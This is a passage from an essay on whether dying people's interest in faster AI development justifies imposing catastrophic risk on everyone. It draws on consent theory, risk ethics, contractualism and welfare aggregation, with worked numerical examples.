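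These people had thought about AI far more than most, so we can't infer from their views what old and sick people want in general. But their views do show that having little time left, or losing someone who had little time left, doesn't reliably make people want AI developed faster. Bostrom expects such exceptions. His claim is about what would serve people's narrow interests, and he warns that they may say they want something else. People may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about their grandchildren or future generations, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds most respectable.

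A poll that compared the old with the young, or the sick with the healthy, would therefore be hard to interpret. If older people wanted slower AI, the reason might be that they are less willing to take risks or that they expect less from the technology. Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking everyone to assume the same odds of a cure and of a catastrophe, and then asking how long they would wait. They could also ask each person to choose twice, once when the catastrophe would kill only that person and once when it would kill everyone.

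## Can people consent to a risk that falls on everyone?

A dying woman who takes a drug that endangers only her is making a decision that belongs to her, but if the drug could also kill her neighbours, she would be deciding for them too. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not merely for that person's own good. Mill thought people should also be free to do things that affect others, but only with those others' "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". American drug law is stricter, since a dying patient must meet conditions that have nothing to do with protecting anyone else. Still, Mill's rule, known as the harm principle, explains why her case for taking the drug is strong when the risk is hers alone and would be much weaker if her neighbours shared it.

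Consent changes what other people may do to a person. A surgeon commits an assault if he cuts someone open without her permission. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person can permit acts that would otherwise violate her rights if she is competent, chooses voluntarily and understands what she is authorizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this doctrine replaced medicine's assumption that the doctor knows best during the 20th century.

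The doctrine of informed consent protects refusal at least as strongly as acceptance. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent points out that researchers must respect refusals even when a lack of volunteers stops them from developing a drug that would help many people. So a dying woman can volunteer for a dangerous experiment, but she can't volunteer her healthy neighbour, no matter how likely the experiment is to find a cure for the woman's disease. A company that risks everyone's life to find cures with AI is doing something closer to experimenting on the neighbour.

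### The veto problem

If medical consent applied unchanged to AI, one refusal among eight billion people would be enough to stop it. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a more general dilemma that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson set out in 2006. If everyone whom a large project might harm has a veto, no such project can go ahead. Without that veto, some people will face a risk that they refused. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

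Giving everyone a veto might not settle what to do about AI. Suppose Josh Cason, who objected on behalf of the terminally ill to a moratorium, could veto a pause, and Häggström could veto further development. Both options would then be forbidden. The veto gives an answer only if one option counts as doing nothing, and the two sides disagree about which one does.

Jukka Varelius, another philosopher whom Häggström cites, defends a collective form of informed consent. He would keep the veto for some cases and otherwise give each person power in proportion to what she has at stake. For example, a landowner should not be able to block the use of a field that means nothing to her if other people need it to survive. This is sensible for fields but gives little guidance on AI, because nearly everyone has a life at stake. Dying people can claim the larger stake because they will lose everything if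 society waits, and young people can claim it because they have more years to lose if society goes ahead.

The closest parallel may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. If a government sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, nobody on Earth could opt out. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, compares three kinds of consent that might make such a decision legitimate:

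- **Explicit consent** means that people actually agree. It is the most convincing kind, but nobody could collect it from the whole world, and future generations can't give it at all.
- **Implied consent** means that people have accepted something similar. One might argue that anyone who drives to work has accepted a comparable danger. But this requires a reliable measure of both dangers, and nobody has one for AI.
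- **Hypothetical consent** means that people would agree under suitable conditions, for instance if they were fully rational. It is easy to obtain because nobody has to ask anyone, which is also what makes it suspect.

Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence could serve as an argument from hypothetical consent, since it estimates what would be good for people who care about their own survival. Wong explains that such arguments are weak because the consent adds nothing if the values built into the imagined choice already justify the decision, and because people with different ideas of a good life may reject those values. Someone who doesn't want to live for centuries hasn't agreed to gamble on superintelligence just because a rational person with other wishes would.

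Wong argues that the kind of consent geoengineering needs depends on what one thinks democracy requires. People who believe in direct participation will want explicit consent, while people who believe in representation may be satisfied if legitimate institutions decide, even if not everyone agrees. The second group could accept a decision about AI that many individuals oppose, but only from institutions that represent everyone in danger. No parliament represents the whole world, and neither does a company's board, which doesn't represent even the company's own customers.

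### What Häggström asks for

Häggström has described his position on consent in different ways. In the 2025 paper, he concluded that the medical notion of informed consent is poorly suited to large engineering projects. But he did not think AI companies were free to proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understand the subject. In 2026, he wrote that he had insisted on informed consent in the earlier paper, which is true only in a loose sense. He also made his demand more specific, writing that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, but that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is the least one could ask for.

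If American voters chose a president who promised to build superintelligence, that might satisfy the first demand but would not satisfy the second, since Americans are about 4% of humanity. The second demand fits the danger better, because an AI catastrophe would not be confined to one country, but it is much harder to meet, as nobody has ever held a world referendum. Hansson's objection applies to both, because even if a majority agreed, the minority still would not have consented.

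The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for going ahead without asking anybody. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In a report that Häggström quotes, three of them concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that at the time, and the rest of humanity was unaware of the possible danger.

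Consent to AI would also have to specify how much risk people were accepting in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases. Like a patient who has agreed to only one operation, voters who approved one AI system would not have approved its successors.

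### When may people impose a risk without consent?

Since universal consent is impossible, philosophers and lawyers have looked for other ways to justify risks to people who never agreed to them. Utilitarians consider total benefits and harms, so they draw no moral line between exposing yourself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing another person to the same danger for the same purpose, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes. This makes the comparison between drugs and AI simpler, but it ignores the difference that matters most to critics of the comparison.

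At the other extreme, a rule that nobody may impose any risk on anyone without permission would forbid driving, cooking on gas and having visitors during flu season. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways that people who believe in such a right could avoid this result. They can say that very small risks don't violate the right, or that people may override it if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right is probably untenable unless someone can say how small a risk is small enough. For AI, that threshold would have to be very low. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he doubts that such averages are a reliable guide when the probability is tiny.

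**Reciprocity.** Drivers endanger each other about equally, so none of them has much of a complaint about the others. The legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of accident law on this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), and argued that it protects individuals better than weighing costs and benefits does. Under his theory, a person who injures someone should have to pay only if he has no good excuse and the injury came from a nonreciprocal risk, one that the victim did not impose in return.

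AI developers impose a risk on the rest of us that we don't impose on them, even though they would die in a catastrophe too. Similarly, a pilot who flies low over a town could die in a crash, but the people in their houses pose no danger to him. The losses would also be unequal. A patient with six months to live would lose one-hundredth as much time as a healthy person with 50 years left, so if she demands that developers hurry, she is asking others to risk far more than she does.

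Fletcher's theory concerns who should pay after an accident, so it doesn't directly forbid anything. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects even that use of it. He argues that liability should depend more on which party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The first consideration counts against AI developers, since they can stop, while bystanders can't avoid the risk. The second counts somewhat in developers' favor if cures would reach everybody, but less so if most of the early benefit would go to shareholders or people who are already ill.

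**Compensation.** Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considered letting people impose some risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they injure. This works tolerably well for repairable harms, such as a dented car, but nobody would be left to pay or be paid after human extinction. Developers could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, but payment without agreement is a forced sale, and most people would presumably want a high price for risking their children's lives. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues for a related limit, that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Imposing a risk of AI catastrophe would very clearly violate that limit.

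Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk but allows exposure when it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic meets this test for most people. AI might meet it one day, if the danger were low and the benefits widely shared. At present, a few companies decide how much risk to take, and nobody has guaranteed the people who bear it a share of the gain.

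### A theory that favors the dying

At first, contractualism seems to be the moral theory most opposed to risking other people's lives. T. M. Scanlon, who developed it, holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and don't let many small ones add up to outweigh a large one. They would therefore save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache.

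Johann Frick extended the theory to risk by discounting each person's complaint by the chance that the harm will happen to her. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the idea with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children would die. Frick would choose the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. Officials could then honestly tell each family that they had done what was best for their child.

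By the same reasoning, launching a risky AI would be justified if it improved everyone's prospects. The case is harder if it improves some people's prospects and worsens others'. For example, one woman might have two years to live and another, who is healthy, might have 50. A successful AI would add 40 years to the life of anyone alive when it is launched. Developers could launch it now with a 10% risk of killing everyone, or in ten years with a 1% risk.

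| | Expected years if AI is launched now | Expected years if it is launched in ten years | Loss from the option that is worse for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying woman | 37.8 | 2 | 35.8 |
| Healthy woman | 81 | 89.2 | 8.2 |

The dying woman has the stronger complaint, so on Frick's view developers should launch now. This would be true even if she were the only patient and the other eight billion people were healthy, because Frick doesn't add different people's complaints together. In this example, the launch would be justified at any risk below 31%. A utilitarian who added up the years would be far more cautious. If 8% of people would die during the wait, roughly the share of humanity that dies in a decade, the launch would increase the total only if the risk were below about 4.6%.

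Of the theories considered here, Frick's is therefore the most favorable to a gamble that mainly benefits the dying. This is because the dying woman's claim depends on what she would lose by waiting, regardless of her willingness to take risks. The theory also excludes impersonal reasons, so the end of humanity counts only through its harm to each individual.

Rüger's main objection is that Frick lets morality depend too much on who knows what. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether the villain shoots Zeta, whose box won't stop the bullet, or shoots at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will crack and leave them with minor but permanent injuries. Contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at that box, since a 1-in-26 chance of death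 is better than a near-certain injury of this size. Frick's view would then require you to let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

The AI example has the same defect. Suppose 8% of people have the dying woman's disease but nobody has been tested. Everyone can expect about 82 years of life if developers wait and 78 if they launch now, so Frick would recommend waiting. Once people get their test results, he would have to recommend an immediate launch, although neither the AI nor the number of sick people has changed.

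Rüger thinks contractualists should look at the outcomes people end up with instead of their prospects. In the vaccine case, this means choosing the vaccine that results in paralysed legs, because the alternative is almost certain to kill somebody. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma. If contractualists judge by outcomes, they will struggle to justify the risks in most public policy, and if they judge by prospects, it is unclear how their view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people had to live under.

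Judging by outcomes might protect healthy people less than expected. The deaths in the vaccine case are practically certain, while a launch with a 10% risk would probably kill nobody, and waiting makes the dying woman's death certain. Contractualists who ignore how unlikely a bad outcome is must forbid the launch, and probably driving as well. If they instead discount the outcome by its probability, the dying woman's complaint is again stronger than the healthy woman's. A contractualist who wants to avoid this conclusion probably has to give weight to how many people are at risk, at least when nearly everyone's life is at stake.

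### Delay also kills people who never agreed to it

The best reply to these worries about consent is that sick people who die during a pause in AI development haven't agreed to the pause either. If an AI company needs healthy people's consent before it risks their lives, a dying woman may wonder why those people can vote for a pause that takes away her chance of a cure.

One advocate of faster AI has compared the deaths that would occur during a pause with the risk it would remove, using an opponent's cautious figure of a 2% risk of catastrophe. If a ten-year pause halved that risk, it would remove a 1% chance of death for the average person. But about 68 million people a year would die in the meantime, or 680 million in all, so the average person would have some 8% chance of dying during the pause. Even with a two-year pause, the chance of dying while waiting would exceed the chance removed.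 The opponent accepted the arithmetic on the assumption that future lives count for nothing, but expected a pause to remove more than one percentage point of risk every year.

The calculation favors AI because it assumes that AI would prevent all those deaths from the first day. If AI prevented only one in ten, the ten-year pause would cause slightly fewer deaths than it prevented. But supporters of a pause should acknowledge that some people would die because of it, and that many of them can be identified today.

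A pause differs from a catastrophe in a way that matters for consent, because the public can change its mind about a pause. Sick people can campaign against it while it lasts, and voters can end it if it turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could reverse an extinction. Being able to end a pause later still doesn't help a patient who dies in its first year.

### Is a delayed cure a harm?

Readers of Bostrom's paper argued about whether stopping AI would harm the sick or merely fail to help them. One wrote that someone who prevented the development of a cure for his cancer would have harmed him, whatever they called it, because "I still died." His opponent answered that nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, but people do sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer. In his view, the disease kills the sick person, who has no right to the results of other people's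 research.

The advocate of speed then argued that a man who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head surely harms the patient. A government that forbids companies to develop AI also uses force to block help, he said, unlike a scientist who chooses to retire. His opponent agreed about the gunman but not about the government. He replied that if someone forced a scientist to retire, she would have a complaint, but the patients her future discoveries might have saved would not.

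The advocate is right that blocking a rescue is worse than not attempting one. But the surgeon is ready to operate on a particular patient with a method that works, while the cures that an AI pause would delay don't exist yet, and nobody knows which patients they would save. A pause falls somewhere between stopping the surgeon and closing a laboratory, and the closer the cures are, the more it resembles stopping the surgeon.

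The surgeon also endangers nobody else. Suppose an ambulance driver can reach a dying man in time only by speeding through a crowded market. A police officer stops the ambulance, and the man dies. If the danger to the crowd was serious, the officer did not wrong the man, who had no right to a rescue that endangered others. If the chance of hitting anyone was one in a billion, the officer had no good excuse. Calling the result a "harm" settles less than either side hoped, because whether the officer acted wrongly depends on how dangerous the rescue was. The advocate of speed admitted that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

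### Whose side is right to try on?

The right-to-try movement objects to government barriers between patients and companies willing to help them, which gives some support to people who think a pause in AI development would wrong the sick. A legal ban on AI development is also such a barrier. On this reasoning, the government should have to justify the ban to the sick, and it isn't enough to say that the disease, not the ban, kills them.

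Right-to-try laws let manufacturers refuse to provide a drug, so they don't support a complaint against AI developers who choose to slow down. If a company decides that its next model is too dangerous to build, a cancer patient may be bitterly disappointed, but right-to-try reasoning doesn't entitle her to have it built.

That reasoning also does not extend easily to risks to third parties, because its supporters defend a patient's freedom to risk her own life. The 2018 Act does not address treatments that could infect other people, but this looks like an oversight rather than a deliberate decision to let patients endanger the public.

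Nozick thought that when society forbids someone a risky activity for the safety of others, it should compensate them for the disadvantage. If people with epilepsy may not drive, the rest of us should help them get around. By the same principle, a government that stopped the most dangerous AI projects would owe something to patients who don't have time to wait. It could exempt specialized medical systems that pose little danger to others, pay for more trials of existing drugs and help patients get unproven ones. Some patients would still die waiting, and no payment could make up for that, but the people made safer by the pause would at least bear part of the burden.

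## How much should a dying person's risk appetite count in a collective decision?

Eight billion people can't each have a veto, so any decision about advanced AI will expose some people to more risk than they would accept, or deny others a chance they would take. Somebody has to combine the different levels of risk that people would accept into a single limit for everyone.

*Should GPT exist?* (2023) by Scott Aaronson defines one kind of personal threshold, the Faust parameter, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The 2% limit mentioned earlier was Aaronson's own, though he wrote only that it "might be as high as 0.02". He would take that risk for knowledge, such as what came before the Big Bang, and someone hoping for a cure might accept more. A smaller reward would justify less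 risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Hardly any passenger would agree, although the risk is only half of Aaronson's figure.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% threshold for his estimate of the danger from AI, and he corrected them the next month in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* His actual estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. One reader had told him that no reasonable estimate of the danger could be below about 30%. If that reader was right, Aaronson would have had to oppose AI by his own threshold.

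Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a matter of individual judgement and declines to give his own. He says only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts at more than 10%. He and Aaronson face the same AI risk, so they can't each have the level they prefer.

### A hundred people and one gamble

Suppose 100 people must decide together whether to launch an AI that will either work or immediately kill them all. Five of them are dying. They have half a year left and would live 20 years if the AI worked. The other 95 are healthy, with 40 years left, and would gain one more year. Everyone values all years equally and cares only about their own life. By the threshold formula, each dying person would accept a risk of up to 97.5%, and each healthy person a risk of up to 2.4%.

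The group's threshold depends on how it combines these preferences. The last column shows how many of the 100 people would have to be dying for the group to accept a 10% risk.

| Rule | Highest risk the group accepts | Dying people needed to accept a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 2.4% | 100 |
| Majority vote | 2.4% | 51 |
| Add up life-years | 4.8% | 16 |
| Add up range-normalized utilities | 7.2% | 8 |
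| Consider only the person with the least time left | 97.5% | 1 |

In a majority vote, the dying have no influence until they outnumber the healthy, and then the group's threshold jumps from 2.4% to 97.5%. The last rule is an extreme form of priority for the worse off, since it would let one dying person commit 99 healthy people to a gamble that would probably kill them.

Adding up life-years and adding up range-normalized utilities are both social welfare functions, rules that combine the welfare of individuals into one ranking of outcomes for society. Life-years are the simpler of the two to add. Without AI, the 100 people can expect 3,802.5 years between them, and if it works they can expect 3,995. If p is the probability that it kills them, launching it raises the expected total when

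(1 − p) × 3,995 > 3,802.5, or p < 4.8%.

Range normalization rescales each person's utilities before adding them up, so that her worst outcome counts 0 and her best counts 1. Here, immediate death counts 0 for everyone and success counts 1. Without AI, a dying person's half a year out of a possible 20 years counts 0.025, and a healthy person's 40 years out of a possible 41 count 0.976. These scores add up to 92.8, compared with 100 if the AI works, so the group should accept a risk of up to 7.2%. In this example, that is also the average of the 100 personal thresholds.

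Thresholds of 4.8% and 7.2% are both higher than the 95 healthy people would choose and far lower than the five dying people would. If people valued extra years less, for example by valuing a lifespan at its square root, adding utilities would instead give a threshold of 4.2% without normalization and 5.4% with it.

Growiec and Prettner warn that, in practice, a few leaders may decide for everyone. They point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of roughly 10% to 25% in interviews and have kept building more powerful systems. Competition may make such leaders feel they have no choice. Either way, humanity could take a gamble that its average member would refuse, and the preferences of the dying would matter only if the people in charge happened to share them.

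### Why normalization favors the dying

Range normalization puts short and long possible lives on the same scale. That scale covers 20 years for a dying person and 41 for a healthy one, so each year counts about twice as much for the dying person. At a 10% risk, a dying person gains 17.5 years on average and a healthy person loses 3.1. One dying person's gain therefore outweighs the losses of five healthy people if the group adds up years, and of eleven if it normalizes them first.

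Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the method by deriving it from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining people's preferences. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the idea that if two people want opposite things equally strongly and nobody else cares, fairness requires society to be indifferent between the two options. They measure how strongly a person wants something by how much of her chance at her best outcome she would give up for it.

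Suppose a dying woman and a healthy man must decide together whether to accept an AI with a 50% chance of killing them both. On average, she would gain 9.5 years of life and he would lose 19.5. Under Karni and Weymark's principle this is almost a tie, because her gain and his loss are each a little under half of that person's scale. If they added up their years instead, they would accept a risk of at most 34%.

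Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their method treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not, and they defend this as an ethical judgement rather than a factual claim. The judgement is attractive when nobody can compare two people's happiness, because it stops a man who says he enjoys life ten times as much as his neighbours from outvoting nine of them. It is less attractive when the difference is easy to measure, as when one person has 40 years left to lose and another has six months.

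The method can give especially strange results when success would add very little to a dying person's life. If AI could extend a woman's life only from six months to a year, a launch with a 10% risk would gain her about five months on average. That gain is 40% of her scale, so it would outweigh the losses of five healthy people, who would lose more than 15 years between them.

People could also exploit the method if the group asked them for their thresholds instead of calculating them from medical records. A supporter of a launch could claim to accept a 100% risk, and an opponent could claim to accept none. If everyone did this, the average threshold would equal the percentage of supporters, so 11 supporters would defeat 89 opponents when the risk is 10%. Exaggeration wouldn't help in a majority vote, where each person can only say yes or no.

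The result can also depend on options nobody wants. If someone proposed a second AI project with a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of giving the healthy 82 years and the dying 20, the group would reject it. But 82 years would now be the best possible outcome for a healthy person, so it would count as 1, and each of her years would count half as much as before. The group's threshold for the original project would rise from 7.2% to 11.5%, although that project hadn't changed. Dhillon and Mertens accept this because they think the strength of a preference can be measured only by comparison with other options. It is a serious weakness in a decision that could kill everyone, because whoever draws up the list of options could change the answer.

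### When everyone could gain centuries

The healthy and the dying disagree in the example because AI offers the healthy so little. In Bostrom's model, anyone alive after a successful launch can expect another 1,400 years. That raises each healthy person's threshold from 2.4% to 97.1%, and each dying person's is above 99.9%. If the only options are to launch now or never, all 100 people accept a 10% risk, or even a 90% one. Adding life-years and adding normalized utilities both give a threshold of 97.3%, because the range between the worst and best outcomes is now the same for everyone.

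But the healthy can also wait. Suppose the group can launch now with a 10% risk or in ten years with a 1% risk, and that cures arrive on launch day. If the group waits, the healthy will all survive until the launch, but the dying will all die before the cures arrive.

| | Expected years if AI is launched now | Expected years if it is launched in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dying person | 1,260 | 0.5 |
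| Healthy person | 1,260 | 1,396 |

Each dying person loses almost 1,260 years of life if the group waits, and each healthy person loses 136 if it launches now. A majority would vote to wait, while giving everyone a veto would block both options. If the group adds up life-years, it should wait if nine or fewer of its 100 members are dying, and launch now otherwise. Normalization gives the same answer here because the best outcomes for the two groups, 1,400 and 1,410 years, are almost equal. On Frick's version of contractualism, a single dying person would justify launching now.

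So if the reward is large enough, the sick and the healthy can agree that AI is worth a big risk but still disagree about when to take it. About 8% of humanity dies in a decade, so with these invented odds the decision would be fairly close. It would be less close if waiting removed more of the risk. For example, if the risk of launching now were 20% instead of 10%, the group should wait unless at least 20 of the 100 were dying.

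### The dead-anyway effect

Economists have faced a similar problem in working out how much a government should spend to save lives. They usually start with willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to reduce her own risk of death. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) showed why this measure can mislead when some people are close to death.

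Suppose a man has a 90% chance of surviving the year, a woman has a 10% chance, and money is worth nothing to either of them after death. Each dollar spent on treatment has an expected cost of 90 cents to him but only 10 cents to her, because she will probably die anyway. She will therefore pay about nine times as much as he will for the same small improvement in the chance of survival. This doesn't mean her life is worth nine times as much as his, because a dollar is worth only one-ninth as much to her as it is to him.

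Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect. Becker, Murphy and Philipson later made the same point about heavy spending in the last months of life. Pratt and Zeckhauser also apply it to Russian roulette. Most people think removing the only bullet from a six-shot revolver is worth more than removing one of four. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four, because with three bullets left he still has an even chance of dying, in which case he would have no use for the money.

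A patient who pays for her own treatment becomes more reluctant to spend as her money runs down. When the public pays, this restraint disappears, and the money comes from everyone, including many people who will survive and could have used it. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that a government should not spend public money as freely as a dying patient would spend her own.

To work out how much a government should spend, they ask what people would agree to before knowing how rich or how ill they would be. If everyone turned out equally rich, and every life saved were equally long and good, people would want each public dollar to go where it prevented the most deaths, whether it paid for one patient's operation or for a guardrail that made a road slightly safer for a million drivers. To get this result from willingness to pay, a government should multiply what each person would pay by what a dollar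 is worth to her. The woman in the example would pay nine times as much as the man, but a dollar is worth one-ninth as much to her, so the two count equally.

Public sympathy often favors the patient over the drivers. Pratt and Zeckhauser recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Schelling wrote that people will mail in coins to help her, but few will mourn the loss of a hospital tax that would have prevented more deaths. Courts can add to the imbalance. When a California health insurer refused to cover a bone marrow transplant, a treatment that later failed in trials, for a woman with advanced breast cancer, her heirs won $89 million.

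### What insurance and heirs change

The dead-anyway effect depends on the assumption that a person's money loses most of its value when she dies. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, showed that whether this assumption holds depends on insurance and on whether she has someone to leave the money to.

They first consider a person with no heirs who can buy a fair annuity, a contract that pays her only if she survives. If her chance of survival falls, the same savings buy larger payments, because the insurer is less likely to have to make them. She will be richer if she lives, so she is willing to pay more for a better chance of living. Her willingness to pay still rises with the danger, but not for the reason Pratt and Zeckhauser gave.

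A father whose family depends on his salary, and who can't get life insurance, may respond in the opposite way. If he dies, his salary will stop, and his children will then need his savings more than he needs them now. As his illness gets worse, he may become less willing to spend those savings on a treatment that will probably fail. Breyer and Felder conclude that greater danger can lower willingness to pay when a person cares about her heirs and her death would eliminate much of her wealth. They find the evidence from real people inconclusive. In one study they cite, people usually offered more to reduce a risk when it was small to begin with. A government that corrected for the dead-anyway effect in every case could therefore make some of its estimates worse.

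Concern for heirs matters even more for AI risk, because a catastrophe would kill them too, and no insurer would be left to pay anyone. In the 100-person example, a dying mother who valued her healthy daughter's years as much as her own would accept a risk of at most 34%, rather than 97.5%. If the daughter valued her mother's years equally, her threshold would rise from 2.4% to 34%. So people who love each other would disagree much less about AI risk than people of the same ages and health who cared only about themselves.

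### Correcting a threshold for what it costs

Pratt and Zeckhauser wrote about public money, but their reasoning also applies to shared danger. A person's threshold is the most added risk of death she would accept for a successful AI, just as her willingness to pay is the most money she would give up for a benefit. The dying woman would accept 97.5 percentage points of risk, and the healthy man 2.4. But she loses less with each added point. She would have 20 years to live if the AI worked, so each point takes an average of 0.2 years from her, compared with 0.41 from him.

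In this example, normalization takes a simple average of the thresholds, which gives 7.2% but ignores differences in how many years people stand to lose. Weighting each person's threshold by the years she would have if the AI worked corrects this and gives 4.8%, the same result as adding up life-years. People would also choose 4.8% if they had to decide before they knew whether they were among the five or the 95, because each could then expect 38 years without AI and almost 40 if it succeeded.

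The correction still leaves the dying with a lot of influence. They are 5% of the group but would receive about half of the life-years that a successful AI would add, and their gain is why the group's threshold is twice what the healthy would choose for themselves. The correction removes the extra influence that comes from having little to stake. At a 10% risk, each dying person stakes only 18 days of expected life, compared with four years for each healthy person.

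This rule seems the fairest of the five for the example, at least if years of life are what matter. It counts a dying person's hope of a cure in full, but doesn't treat her willingness to risk her own last months as a reason to risk other people's decades. But it gives no weight to people's attitudes to risk, so a cautious patient and a bold one with the same prognosis count the same. The 95 healthy people would also still face twice the risk they would accept, and their consent would be only hypothetical.

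### Why drug access needs no common scale

Now suppose the gamble is a drug instead of an AI. It has a 90% chance of killing anyone who takes it and a 10% chance of giving the same benefits as before. The five dying people take it and gain a year and a half each on average, while the 95 healthy people refuse it and lose nothing. Nobody has to decide whether a dying person's year counts the same as a healthy person's, or how many cautious people one bold person can outweigh. A sixth dying patient who hates risk can refuse it too.

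Pratt and Zeckhauser make a similar distinction between private and public benefits. When a benefit goes to one person at a time, as an expensive medicine does, people who value it highly can choose a health plan that covers it, and others can choose a cheaper plan. When everyone shares the benefit, as with new medical knowledge, somebody has to add up what it is worth to all of them. Regulators face the second problem when they set one standard of proof for a whole disease, but a patient can still refuse an approved drug. With AI, the five and the 95 would all get the same launch date and the same risk.
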